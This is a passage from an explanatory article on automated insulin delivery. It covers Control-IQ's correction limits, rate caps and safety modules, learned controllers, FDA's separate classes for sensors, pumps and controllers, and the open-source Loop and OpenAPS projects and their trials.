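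Control-IQ assumes that insulin stays active for five hours. It also counts any basal insulin above or below the programmed rate, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*. The 780G lets the user change the assumed duration, and ADCES lists two hours as the setting for the most aggressive delivery. Since rapid-acting insulin often lasts up to five hours, the two-hour setting serves mainly to increase delivery rather than to reflect how long the insulin lasts.

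### How Control-IQ limits its own corrections

The user guide for the Mobi pump from Tandem Diabetes Care describes Control-IQ as a set of thresholds applied to a 30-minute forecast. The user can switch to different thresholds for sleep or exercise but can't customize them. All figures are in mg/dL:

| Setting | Basal can stop | Basal falls | Basal rises | Automatic correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
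| Normal | 70 or below | 112.5 or below | 160 or above | 180 or above |
| Sleep | 70 or below | 112.5 or below | 120 or above | None |
| Exercise | 80 or below | 140 or below | 160 or above | 180 or above |

When the forecast reaches 180, Control-IQ calculates the dose that would bring glucose to 110 but delivers only 60% of it, as *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* reports. For the user in the example, a forecast of 220 calls for a full correction of 2.2 units, so the pump gives about 1.3, before any allowance for active insulin. It then gives no automatic correction for 60 minutes. The same wait applies after a user-started dose, so the three doses in half an hour could not happen. Tandem says both rules are meant to avoid "insulin stacking."

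A single automatic correction also can't exceed 6 units, but this cap protects some users much more than others. For a user with a correction factor of 50, the 60% rule would produce 6 units only at a forecast of 610 mg/dL, so the cap hardly matters. For someone who needs more insulin and has a correction factor of 15, it applies from a forecast of 260 mg/dL. Users can cancel a correction while the pump is delivering it, but the pump doesn't beep or vibrate when one starts, so they would have to notice an icon in the app.

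### Caps on the rate

Most systems also limit how fast the controller may deliver basal insulin. Omnipod 5 can deliver up to 400% of its learned basal rate. On twiist the user sets the maximum, and ADCES recommends five times the highest programmed basal rate. Control-IQ calculates its maximum from the user's correction factor, recent daily insulin use and insulin on board, so a wrong correction factor can distort both the dose and the maximum.

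Limits can also fail at the extremes of body size. The original Control-IQ required users to weigh at least 55 pounds and take at least 10 units of insulin a day. With Control-IQ+, announced in March 2025, Tandem Diabetes Care widened the ranges to 20–440 pounds and 5–200 units a day. The FDA's safety summary for the 780G gives a range of 8–250 units a day.

### Suspensions and time-outs

Like the 670G in Manual Mode, Control-IQ can suspend basal insulin based on a glucose forecast, though it still lets the user give a bolus. Medtronic now sells its predictive suspension as separate software for use when the closed loop is off, according to the February 2026 clearance on Innolitics.

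A controller that forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead still has to subtract insulin on board. In the stacking example, most of the effect of the 6 units comes more than half an hour after the last dose. By the time the forecast shows a low, suspending basal insulin can do little to offset the excess.

Time-outs limit how long a controller may stay at minimum or maximum delivery or continue without data. Like the 670G, the 780G falls back to a fixed rate, and then to manual mode, after too long at either limit. Omnipod 5 switches to a limited mode after a prolonged suspension if the user doesn't clear the alarm. But after prolonged maximum delivery, it stays in automatic mode and prompts the user to check the sensor and find the cause.

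When sensor readings stop, Control-IQ can keep adjusting insulin and giving corrections for 20 minutes. It then returns to the programmed rate, capped at 3 units an hour. The iLet has no manual mode, so it prompts the user for fingerstick readings and uses them to set doses. After 72 hours it stops delivering insulin, and the user needs another supply.

### Controllers that tune themselves

A controller that learns the user's insulin needs can gradually come to overestimate them. Omnipod 5 recalculates its basal rate from total daily insulin, and its cap is 400% of that rate. If the learned rate rises from 0.8 to 1.2 units an hour, the cap rises from 3.2 to 4.8. A relative cap can therefore stop a sudden jump but not a gradual climb. Preventing the climb requires a fixed limit on the learned rate itself. Manufacturers keep their algorithms secret, so it is hard for outsiders to check how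 tight such limits are.

Users can also cause dosing errors by entering false information. The iLet learns its meal doses from meal announcements, and ADCES warns against trying to bring down high glucose by announcing a meal that the user isn't going to eat. A false announcement triggers insulin for food that isn't eaten, disrupts the learning, and makes later lows more likely.

### A separate module with a veto

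If a controller uses the same forecast to choose a dose and to check it, the check will miss errors in the forecast. Designers can reduce this risk by putting some limits in a separate safety module, which receives the proposed dose and can cut or block it. *Coming of age* reports that many algorithms include safety modules that cap the insulin on board or the delivery rate, or suspend insulin when glucose is low or falling. Even a crude rule, such as giving no insulin when glucose is below 70, can be useful because it doesn't depend on the forecast being right.

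Protection against overdosing depends on the sensor and the software. In Control-IQ's six-month trial, which assigned 112 people to the controller and 56 to a pump without automation, the safeguards failed to catch two software faults, according to the FDA memo posted on Innolitics. One made the pump stop basal insulin and give correction doses when it shouldn't have, so it delivered too much insulin several times. The other wrongly suspended insulin in about 45 people, one of whom developed raised ketones. Nobody had severe hypoglycemia. The investigators paused the trial while they looked into the faults, and software patches fixed both.

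### The cost of caution

Each of these limits also blocks or delays some doses that the user needs. For a user with a correction factor of 50 and a Control-IQ forecast of 300 mg/dL, the full correction is 3.8 units, but the pump gives 2.3. That would bring glucose down to about 186, which is still out of range, and the pump can't give another automatic correction for an hour. A higher basal rate makes up part of the difference. During sleep the controller gives no automatic corrections, so it can add insulin only by raising the basal rate.

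*Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology* examined this tradeoff in everyday use. More aggressive basal rates, carbohydrate ratios and correction factors were each associated with more time in range and slightly more hypoglycemia. For the correction factor, the predicted increase in hypoglycemia was negligible, which suggests that many users' settings are more cautious than they need to be. The evidence is observational, so people with more aggressive settings may also differ in other ways, such as how reliably they dose for meals.

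Excessive caution can also create danger, because frustrated users look for ways around it. ADCES warns 780G users not to enter "fake carbs," meaning food they haven't eaten, to get more insulin. Doing so bypasses the cautious correction rules and gives the controller a false record of what the user ate. Medtronic retuned the 780G's safeguards to be somewhat less cautious so that the pump would drop out of automatic mode less often.

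### Learned controllers

Much recent research tries to replace the hand-designed controller with one that learns its own dosing policy. In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions and comes to favor those that earn a higher score, for example by keeping glucose in range longer. Trial and error with insulin would be unacceptable on patients, so researchers train the software on simulated patients or recorded data. *GUIDE* (2026) reviews several examples. Emerson and colleagues learned a policy from past records alone. Another group trained one agent for high glucose and another for normal glucose, and added a fixed mechanism that suspends insulin when glucose is low.

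The human evidence above is for PID, MPC and Control-IQ, which engineers designed by hand. The evidence for these learned controllers comes from simulations, which have underestimated lows before.

Some researchers try to guarantee safety mathematically. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017) used an insulin system as a test case for automatically finding PID gains that are safe and robust in a mathematical model. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) combines a learned policy with a neural network that forecasts glucose, and checks each dose with a conformal method. Conformal methods use past forecast errors to set a range around the next forecast that should contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The first guarantee depends on the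 patient behaving like the model, and the second normally depends on new data resembling the old.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, then tested them on simulated patients who were not in the training set. Policies that had met the limits in training frequently broke them with the new patients. This is partly because the algorithms limit the average penalty for their actions, which is weaker than a cap on each dose. The bigger problem is that a new patient may absorb insulin faster or respond to it more strongly, and the software can't observe this directly.

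The same team then added a "shield," similar to the separate safety module in older systems. A second network forecasts the glucose level that would follow each proposed dose, and the shield penalizes doses when the forecast is too high or too low. This raised time in range by 13–14% for the stronger algorithms, again in simulation. The test was not of a closed loop, because basal insulin was fixed and the software recommended boluses and meals to simulated patients who might not comply.

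The team switched off the shield's predictive check when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small forecast errors in that range made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending carbohydrate. Outside that range, the check makes a risky dose less likely but doesn't rule it out. The shield blocks all insulin only when glucose is below 60 mg/dL, using a rule that doesn't depend on a forecast.

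## How did regulators come to clear pumps, sensors and controllers separately?

The FDA approved the MiniMed 670G as one fixed product, with a sensor, pump and controller all made by Medtronic. Between March 2018 and December 2019, it created three moderate-risk classes, one for each part, so that a company could sell a controller without also making a pump and a sensor. The first device in the controller class could do more on its own than the 670G, which was in the highest-risk class. The 670G could adjust only basal insulin, while the new controller could also give correction doses without the user's approval.

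### Why fixed systems were a problem

When the FDA authorized the first interoperable pump, it explained that it had previously either cleared a pump as a stand-alone device of moderate risk or approved it as part of a single high-risk system. Someone who preferred another company's sensor had to wait for the pump's maker to put the new combination through review. Three sensors, three pumps and three controllers can be combined into 27 systems, but reviewing each part once takes nine reviews, plus checks that the parts work together.

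US law automatically puts every new type of device in the highest-risk class, whatever its risk, and a company can use the De Novo route to ask for a lower one. Under the test in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the agency must know enough to write special controls that, together with the general rules for all devices, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A device's class therefore depends partly on how well the FDA thinks it can control a danger, as well as on how severe the danger is, so a controller can qualify for a lower class even though an insulin overdose can kill.

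In June 2018 the FDA approved Tandem's Basal-IQ, software that suspends insulin to prevent low blood sugar, as part of a fixed system with the t:slim X2 pump, according to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018). Tandem later filed the software by itself, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* puts it in the moderate-risk controller class.

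### The sensor

The FDA began with the sensor. On March 27, 2018, it authorized the Dexcom G6 as the first integrated continuous glucose monitor, meaning a CGM that may send its readings to other companies' dosing devices. A controller has no independent way to check those readings, so the special controls set minimum accuracy in numbers. Innolitics' *Dexcom G6 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2018) reproduces them:

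| Sensor reading | Close to the blood value | Not wildly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70–180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| All readings | Over 87% within 20% | |

These percentages apply to the lower end of a confidence interval, so a sensor's measured result has to exceed them by a margin that shrinks as the company collects more data. In the G6's studies, 89.9% of readings fell within 20% of the laboratory value.

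The G6's average error was 9.6%, almost the same as the 9.64% of the 670G's sensor. But the G6 didn't need fingerstick calibration, and the FDA let users base treatment decisions on it. The special controls also directly limit the errors that matter most for automatic dosing, which can't be seen in an average. When the sensor reads above 180 mg/dL, no matching blood sample in the study may be below 70, because a controller could respond to such a reading by giving insulin to someone whose glucose is already low. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose clearly rising when it is falling fast.

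At 288 readings a day, 1% is still nearly three readings. The errors might not be spread evenly, since one faulty sensor could produce far more of them than others do.

### The pump and the controller

In February 2019 the FDA authorized Tandem's t:slim X2 as the first alternate controller enabled (ACE) pump, a type of pump that can take dosing commands from separate software. The FDA checked that the pump delivered the programmed amounts accurately, communicated reliably and securely, and had fail-safe modes. It also noted that using separate software creates a risk that the pump may misinterpret a command.

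The FDA already reviewed pumps and sensors separately when, on December 13, 2019, it authorized Tandem's Control-IQ as the first interoperable automated glycemic controller, its name for a controller reviewed separately from the pump it operates. Until then, the 670G had been the only hybrid closed loop with FDA authorization, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

Each De Novo decision gave rivals a device to compare theirs with in a 510(k) filing. Insulet had a pump in the ACE class by September 2019, seven months after Tandem. Rival controllers took longer. Innolitics' *Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* lists 20 decisions between December 2019 and April 2026. Insulet was again the first rival to win clearance, in January 2022, followed by Tidepool, Beta Bionics, DEKA, CamDiab, Medtronic and Diabeloop. The other 12 decisions went to companies that already had a controller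 in the class.

The new routes were not obviously faster. The FDA took about five months to review Control-IQ and 130 days to review Medtronic's first 510(k) for a separate controller, compared with 104 days for the 670G's premarket approval. Later companies probably gain more from knowing the requirements in advance and submitting only one part of the system than from any change in review time.

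The classes have also begun to give users a choice of controller on the same pump. In January 2026, Diabeloop (2026) announced that its DBLG2 controller would run on the twiist pump, which already worked with another controller, with a US launch expected in 2027.

### What a controller's maker has to show

The special controls for controllers are in section 862.1356 of the federal device regulations. They first require clinical data that represent the people who will use the device and cover every use the company claims. A controller meant for several insulins needs data on each, or a clinical reason for leaving one out. The label must rule out use in children except where evidence shows that it is safe. The company must also run a human factors study, which tests whether ordinary users can operate the device safely. Tandem had 60 people try Control-IQ in a simulated setting after the normal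 training, according to Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology* (2019).

Several requirements concern communication. The controller and the devices it connects to must pair securely and share information such as battery level, how much insulin is left and any errors. The controller must stay safe when it receives data outside the expected range. It also needs confirmation that the pump has carried out a command, because otherwise its estimate of insulin on board could be wrong.

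The company must show that treatment stays safe when a connection drops and when it returns. Suppose the controller orders 2 units and the pump delivers them, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the controller repeats the order on reconnecting, the user gets 4 units. The regulation lets the company choose how to prevent this, but requires it to test how the system handles commands, blockages and malfunctions while the connection is down.

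The controller must also log its commands and the confirmations it receives, any malfunctions, alarms and the responses to them, and every connection made or lost. Control-IQ's log includes all its dose calculations, recorded every five minutes, and the user's key presses.

The remaining requirements deal with other companies' products. A controller may take readings only from integrated monitors and send commands only to ACE pumps, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. The controller's maker must set specifications for those devices, name the compatible ones on the label, and agree with their makers on who will report injuries, handle complaints and investigate faults.

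### When a fault lies between two companies

In the example of the repeated dose, the pump carried out two valid commands and the controller reacted to a missing confirmation, so each company could argue that its part worked as designed. An investigator would need the logs from both devices and the specification for how each should respond when the link failed. The FDA listed failure to find the root cause of a malfunction among the risks of this device class, with logging as the remedy.

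The special controls establish who investigates a malfunction, but not who is liable for it. Tandem's plan for Control-IQ covers contracts with the makers of connected devices and specifies who reports and investigates malfunctions. In *A narrative commentary about interoperability in medical devices and data*, Jendle, Adolfsson and colleagues (2023) ask who is liable when a combined system malfunctions and how to determine this, but leave the question open. Under the European directive they discuss, a manufacturer is liable for its own device, and users have some responsibility to follow the instructions. This is clear enough when one part is defective, but much less helpful when every part met its specification and the combination still caused harm.

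"Interoperable" sensors also don't necessarily work with every controller. Dexcom's G6 is cleared in the US to connect only to devices on a list that Dexcom publishes. In practice, a new controller company needs the cooperation of a sensor maker and a pump maker before it can sell anything.

### More patients for the same controllers

Automatic corrections were the largest addition to what the controller could do. Since then the FDA has mostly expanded who may use these devices, although the iLet, which learns meal doses from simple announcements, also automated more of the dosing.

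| Date | Controller | What the decision allowed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Control-IQ | Type 1 diabetes from age 14, with automatic corrections |
| June 2020 | Control-IQ | Children aged 6 to 13 |
| August 2024 | SmartAdjust (Omnipod 5) | Adults with type 2 diabetes |
| August 2025 | SmartGuard (Medtronic) | Use as a separate controller from age 7 |
| April 2026 | Control-IQ+ | Pregnancy with type 1 diabetes |
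| October 2026 | twiist | Adults with insulin-treated type 2 diabetes |

In 2019 Tandem's evaluation found that Control-IQ might not be safe for children under six, because the system required a minimum weight and daily insulin dose. Six months later, when the FDA added ages 6 to 13, it made Tandem include children of those ages in a safety study already required after launch (Innolitics, *Control-IQ Technology*, 2020). By 2025 Tandem had lowered the minimums, and the FDA had cleared Control-IQ+ for children as young as two.

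In type 2 diabetes the body responds poorly to insulin, and many people eventually need to inject it. The first controller the FDA cleared for type 2 diabetes was Insulet's SmartAdjust, for use in adults. The most recent was twiist, whose clearance was supported by a 13-week trial of 307 adults. A1C fell by 0.7 percentage points, time in range rose from 57% to 73%, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia, according to Bellini (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*. The clearance may make insurers more willing to pay for the system.

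Tandem did not change the software for pregnancy. Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026) describes the trial behind the decision, which assigned 91 pregnant women in Canada and Australia to Control-IQ or their usual insulin treatment. The trial mainly measured time with glucose between 63 and 140 mg/dL, a lower range than usual, but the controller has no pregnancy setting. The women therefore ran it mostly in sleep mode, which aims for 112.5 to 120 mg/dL, and generally moved to more aggressive settings as the pregnancy went on.

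The women in the trial wore the G6 sensor, which the FDA had not cleared for use in pregnancy. The agency accepted the results because it did not expect the newer G7 to produce significantly different outcomes. This flexibility is a benefit of reviewing parts separately, but it means some women will use a combination the trial did not test.

Medtronic was late to use the new classes. The FDA approved its 780G pump in 2023 through premarket approval. In August 2025, the FDA cleared the pump's SmartGuard controller as a separate device, which can work with compatible integrated monitors as well as Medtronic's own sensors. According to Innolitics (2025), Medtronic used its competitor's Control-IQ as the comparison device.

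### Changing a controller after clearance

A company generally needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. For some changes to its own product, the company can file a shorter version, the Special 510(k). The FDA's *Special 510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that Dexcom used it for modifications to the G6 in January 2023. Omnipod 5 needs no new filing when it recalculates a user's basal rate, because the rule it uses to learn stays the same.

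A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission for future changes, which it can then make without a separate application for each one if it follows the plan. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in August 2025. A legal summary co-written by Yoo lists three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effect on safety and effectiveness.

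Tandem's plan for Control-IQ+ is much narrower. According to Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2025), the FDA accepted it in May 2025 as part of a filing to add Lyumjev, another insulin. The plan covers only the user guides, which Tandem may update once the FDA clears a compatible pump. It does not allow Tandem to change how the controller calculates a dose.

A plan that covered dosing would be harder to justify. A company could promise to keep a new correction threshold within fixed limits and test each version on simulated patients. But simulators have underestimated lows before, and the plan would remove the FDA's chance to ask for a human trial after seeing the results.

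### The European approach

A medical device needs a CE mark to be sold in the European Union. Higher-risk devices must first be assessed by a notified body, an independent organization accredited by national authorities. Medical devices have traditionally reached Europeans sooner than Americans, as Medtronic's Veo did.

The EU has no counterpart to the three American classes, according to Jendle and colleagues. Each manufacturer defines what its product can connect to, and anyone combining parts from different companies must show that the parts work together. The EU's newer device rules, in force since 2021, moved automated insulin systems up to the highest-risk class, while the United States was moving controllers to a lower one.

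The higher class does not clearly mean stricter testing. Jendle and colleagues found no standard technical specifications for the parts of these systems and no clear guidance on how notified bodies should apply the new classification. Some experts elsewhere have turned to the FDA's numerical criteria instead. The *Consensus statement on standardizing CGM evaluation metrics in Latin America* advises clinicians to favor sensors that meet the agency's special controls.

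### Does equivalence lower the bar?

Critics of 510(k) clearance object that a company only has to show its device is equivalent to an existing one, not prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. If each device is slightly worse than the last, or serves slightly different people, the newest device and its users can differ greatly from those in the original evidence. Tandem compared Control-IQ+ for pregnancy with the version cleared in May 2025, which it had compared with the version cleared that February. A device can also count as equivalent without using the same method. Medtronic's early controllers used PID, while Control-IQ is usually classed as MPC.

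Defenders can reply that the special controls apply to every device in the class, whichever existing device its maker compares it with. This is convincing for sensors, because a rival must meet the same numerical limits as the G6. It is weaker for controllers, because section 862.1356 sets no minimum time in range, no maximum rate of severe low blood sugar, and no trial size or design. The section uses the words "as determined by FDA" ten times, so the agency's reviewers largely decide how high the standard is.

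Regulators have sometimes set a high standard of evidence. Control-IQ was tested in a randomized trial of 168 people, which is better evidence than the uncontrolled study behind the 670G, even though the 670G was in the higher device class. The FDA also examined drift, asking for a new randomized trial or another justification as the controller was extended to new groups of patients.

The evidence for adding Lyumjev was much weaker. In Tandem's study, 179 people who already used Control-IQ switched to the new insulin for 13 weeks, with no control group. Low blood sugar caused a seizure or loss of consciousness in 0.6% of them, compared with 6.1% over three months in a registry of people with type 1 diabetes. But the study's rate was likely to be lower than the registry's whichever insulin participants used, because the registry figures dated from 2016–2018, when few people had automated systems,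 and Tandem had excluded anyone with more than one recent severe episode.

Comparing the participants with themselves is fairer but also inconclusive. They had three severe lows on Lyumjev and none during the roughly 16 days on their previous insulin, but even at the Lyumjev rate, only half an episode would be expected in that time. The FDA also let Tandem use published studies to extend the results to children aged two to five and adults with type 2 diabetes, although neither group was among the participants.

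The FDA's other safeguard is to require studies after a device goes on sale. In its Control-IQ decision, it acknowledged that the trial was too small to compare rates of severe lows or ketoacidosis and that participants were more educated than typical users. None of the 112 people on the controller had a severe low in six months, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per 100 patient-years. The agency therefore ordered Tandem to follow at least 1,354 users for a year, with recruitment targets for groups such as children and people new to pumps. If none of those users had a severe low, the upper limit would fall to about 0.2 per 100 patient-years. The special controls let the FDA demand such a study but do not require one for every new controller.

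## What happened when patients built their own systems?

When the FDA approved the 670G in 2016, some people with type 1 diabetes had already been running automated insulin systems at home for more than a year. They connected existing pumps and sensors using software that patients and their relatives had written and shared for free online. No regulator had reviewed these open-source systems, but thousands of people eventually used them. In 2023 the FDA cleared a controller based on one of them, and the clinical evidence came from people who had used the unapproved version.

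### "We are not waiting"

Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner developed an algorithm that could link an older insulin pump to a glucose sensor. In 2015 they published the code for anyone to use, according to The Hospitalist (2022). Their project is called OpenAPS. The same year, Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and other volunteers developed Loop, an iPhone app. A third project, AndroidAPS, runs the OpenAPS algorithm on an Android phone.

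Manufacturers had not designed their pumps to be controlled from a patient's phone. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, explain that Loop at first relied on Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured remote commands. A small radio device called a RileyLink passed the phone's instructions to the pump. The missing security made the project possible, but it also meant that a stranger could in principle send commands. In April 2019, after months of testing, the volunteers added support for Insulet's Omnipod pump. Based on RileyLink orders, up to 9,000 people may have been using Loop by early 2020.

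The movement's slogan was "We are not waiting." Without these projects, Americans would have had no hybrid closed loop at home until 2017. Many users mainly wanted to sleep. One German woman quoted in *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* remembered the date of her first full night without alarms, June 13, 2018. The movement also wanted people to be able to choose their own pump, sensor and controller. Tidepool, a nonprofit that makes diabetes software, called on manufacturers to publish secure control protocols so that anyone could build a compatible part.

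### How the projects limited the risk

OpenAPS came with cautious defaults. Its limit on extra insulin on board started at zero, so a new system could cut basal insulin but could not build up more than the programmed amount until the user raised the limit. Changes to the basal rate usually lasted 30 minutes unless the controller renewed them, so if the radio link failed, the pump soon went back to its programmed rate.

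AndroidAPS required users to unlock its features in stages. At first the app only suggested changes. After completing a set of objectives, users could let the app reduce insulin automatically, and later let it add some. The stages followed the same order as the JDRF roadmap, but each AndroidAPS user went through them individually, over weeks.

Users also had to build the app from the published code. This kept the projects from distributing a finished medical device, and it made users work through the instructions before the software could deliver insulin. Building the app is an imperfect test of understanding, because someone can follow instructions for compiling it without understanding insulin. The requirement also excludes people who would benefit from the app but lack the time or confidence to build it.

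Anyone could inspect the code and publicly report faults, but somebody still had to fix them. DiSimone (2019), in *Tidepool Loop v1.0*, notes that some requested changes to Loop were not made, largely because the project had no staff.

### The FDA's warning

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients and clinicians against using unauthorized diabetes devices, including automated dosing systems, or combining devices not meant to work together. The agency had received one report of an insulin overdose that needed medical attention.

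Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) describes a patient who used an authorized sensor with unauthorized software that converted its signal into glucose values. An unauthorized dosing system received repeated false high values and gave too much insulin. The FDA could not determine whether the glucose values were wrong or the dosing software had misread the signal. Later that year, the agency's special controls for separate controllers required logs and an agreement on who investigates such faults, protections that a patient who combined unauthorized parts did not have.

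A single case does not show how often these overdoses happened. Nobody had a reliable count of users, and volunteer projects, unlike manufacturers, had no complaints department to pass reports to the FDA.

The FDA kept talking to the community. Tidepool had been meeting agency staff about a regulated version of Loop since May 2018, and they met again a month after the warning.

### What happened to Loop users

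Lum and colleagues followed 558 people aged 1 to 71 for six months after they started using Loop, and gave them no guidance on how to use it. Time in range rose from 67% to 73%, an increase of about 95 minutes a day. The gain was about 10 percentage points at night and 5 during the day. Average A1C fell from 6.8% to 6.5%.

The results for severe lows look even better, but the comparison is weak. Participants reported 181 severe lows per 100 patient-years in the three months before the study and had 18.7 during it. The earlier figure is over four times the general rate that McGill and colleagues cite. It also came from participants' memories, whereas the researchers checked each later event against a definition. Some people may have started Loop because they had just had a bad few months, in which case their rate would probably have fallen anyway.

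The share of people affected is probably a better guide. In the first three months on Loop, 5% of users had a severe low. Tidepool's summary for the FDA, on Innolitics, compares this with 6% over three months in a US registry. By that measure, Loop users were about as likely to have a severe low as other people with type 1 diabetes, and kept their glucose in range for longer. The researchers attributed one of the 51 severe lows to Loop itself.

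The study had no control group, and some of its authors worked for Tidepool, which planned to use the data in its application. Another 241 people enrolled but did not qualify for the analysis, nearly all because they supplied too little data. People who struggled with Loop may have been more likely to drop out.

### The CREATE trial

CREATE, a randomized trial in New Zealand, added the control group that earlier evidence lacked. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 44 people to a modified version of AndroidAPS and 53 to a pump and sensor without automation. About half were children aged 7 to 15. According to The Hospitalist, most participants had never used automated delivery, unlike the enthusiasts who built their own systems.

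| Time in range | At the start | Final two weeks of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source system | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor only | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or more than three hours a day. Part of this came from the control group getting slightly worse, but even a difference of 9.2 points would be a substantial benefit.

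Nobody in either group had a severe low or ketoacidosis. But CREATE covered only about 20 patient-years on the open-source system, so this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 severe lows per 100 patient-years. The participants also used a preproduction pump, so CREATE is better evidence for the algorithm than for the systems people assembled at home.

Smaller studies support the same conclusion. *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a randomized crossover trial in which 20 adults on AndroidAPS did about as well as people on commercial systems. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes to a commercial hybrid* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for open-source systems and Tandem's t:slim among young people in British Columbia.

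### From community Loop to Tidepool Loop

Tidepool announced in 2018 that it would produce a regulated version of Loop. According to DiMe's *Tidepool's Regulatory Journey*, Tidepool wanted people to have the app without knowing how to build it. The FDA received the application in December 2020 and cleared Tidepool Loop on January 23, 2023. The review took 767 days, over seven times as long as the 670G's.

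Tidepool used the Loop study rather than running a new trial. The study included 872 people, both new and existing users. Only 175 of them resembled the intended users of Tidepool Loop: they were at least six years old, used one of two approved insulins, and kept their settings within Tidepool's planned limits at least 90% of the time. Age and choice of insulin probably explain only some of the exclusions, so many people had presumably been using settings that the cleared product would not allow.

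Among the 175, time in range rose from 62% to 70%. They had 42.3 severe lows per 100 patient-years, compared with 22.6 among all new Loop users. The stricter limits weren't associated with fewer severe lows, though the higher rate is based on only 23 events in 14 people. None of these events caused a seizure or loss of consciousness.

The table shows the main changes to the software. The rows on carbohydrate entries and code edits come from DiSimone's 2019 plan, and the other rows also draw on the summary of the cleared product.

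| | Community Loop | Tidepool Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose target | Wider choice | 87–180 mg/dL, with a warning outside 100–115 |
| Level at which insulin stops | Wider choice | 67–110 mg/dL, with a warning outside 74–80 |
| How long insulin acts | User could enter as little as two hours | Six hours |
| Carbohydrate entries | Could come from other food apps | Only those made in Loop |
| Changes to the code | User could make them | None |
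| Getting started | User built the app | Prescription, settings from a clinician, mandatory training |

The change to carbohydrate entries removed the danger that Loop might give insulin for a lunch someone had logged in a diet app without intending to dose for it. DiSimone also rejected the two-hour insulin setting, which the approved 780G offers, as unrealistic.

At least one planned change made the system less cautious. Community Loop filled in 75% of the recommended bolus on the Apple Watch, and Tidepool planned to raise this to 100% to match the phone.

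Tidepool also had to show that it could keep the software safe. It ran more than 2,900 automated tests on every new build and watched 51 people use the app in a simulated setting. In return, the FDA agreed that Tidepool could add compatible pumps and sensors without a new application, as long as it followed procedures the agency had reviewed.

### A cleared app without a pump

Tidepool's algorithm had no pump to run on at first. Medtronic and Tidepool abandoned a joint pump project in 2023, and Insulet put its resources into its own Omnipod 5, according to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*. The algorithm reached patients through Deka, which rewrote it to run inside its own pump. The FDA cleared that system in 2024, and Sequel Med Tech sells it as twiist.

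Deka relied on the same clinical data and tested whether its version behaved like Tidepool's. According to the FDA, the two gave equivalent results on 99.76% of about a million simulated days. Deka reviewed each of the roughly 2,400 days on which they differed and traced the differences to tiny rounding errors that occasionally pushed a number across a threshold.

These tests can show that two programs match, but not that the original is safe for a wider public. When the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, it said it was still uncertain about that wider safety and planned to order a study after launch. Tidepool Loop had not gone on sale when the FDA cleared Deka's version, so the study had not begun. The agency said it would order one for Deka's version instead. So the evidence behind twiist's first clearance came from volunteers using an earlier version of the software with different pumps.

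### Clinicians, parents and self-selected users

If a doctor refuses to discuss an unapproved system, the patient may have to choose insulin settings alone, but a doctor who helps may worry about liability. Oliver, Reddy and colleagues wrote in *Open source automated insulin delivery* (2019) that the legal, governance and risk frameworks were undefined. Two of the five authors worked for the device makers Roche and Dexcom, but many clinicians shared the concern.

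In 2022, Braune and colleagues published an international consensus statement that favored supporting open-source systems in clinical care and gave clinicians practical guidance. The statement does not settle a doctor's liability under any one country's law. Supporting these systems also requires clinicians to be willing to learn about them, according to a commentary reported in ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023).

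Consent is harder when the user is a child, because a parent is accepting the risk on someone else's behalf. In the Loop study, parents or guardians consented for participants under 18, who also agreed themselves. This consent covered sharing data, while the decision to use Loop was the families' own. When the study's 67 participants under seven enrolled in 2019, no hybrid closed loop was approved for their age group in the United States. Their parents were choosing between an unreviewed controller and no controller, and going without one also carried a risk of dangerously low blood sugar at night.

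Critics' strongest objection to the evidence is that people who build their own systems are unusual. Before starting Loop, participants had an average A1C below the usual 7% goal. About 70% lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year, and 85% had a degree or a parent with one. CREATE partly addresses this objection because it randomly assigned the system to people, most of whom had no experience of automation. But trial participants get support that ordinary users may lack. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reports that current open-source systems can run without meal announcements, but still need expert configuration to do so.

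## Can a machine dose for meals without being told about them?

Several systems can already dose for unannounced meals, and one went on sale in Europe in September 2026. In two trials that compared the same system with and without meal announcements, users spent between half an hour and two hours less per day in their target glucose range when meals were unannounced. People who often forget meal doses may lose less time in range, or even gain some.

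### Why meals are hard

A controller typically takes 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal from rising glucose. Its insulin therefore peaks 40 to 55 minutes later than insulin from a bolus taken 15 minutes before eating.

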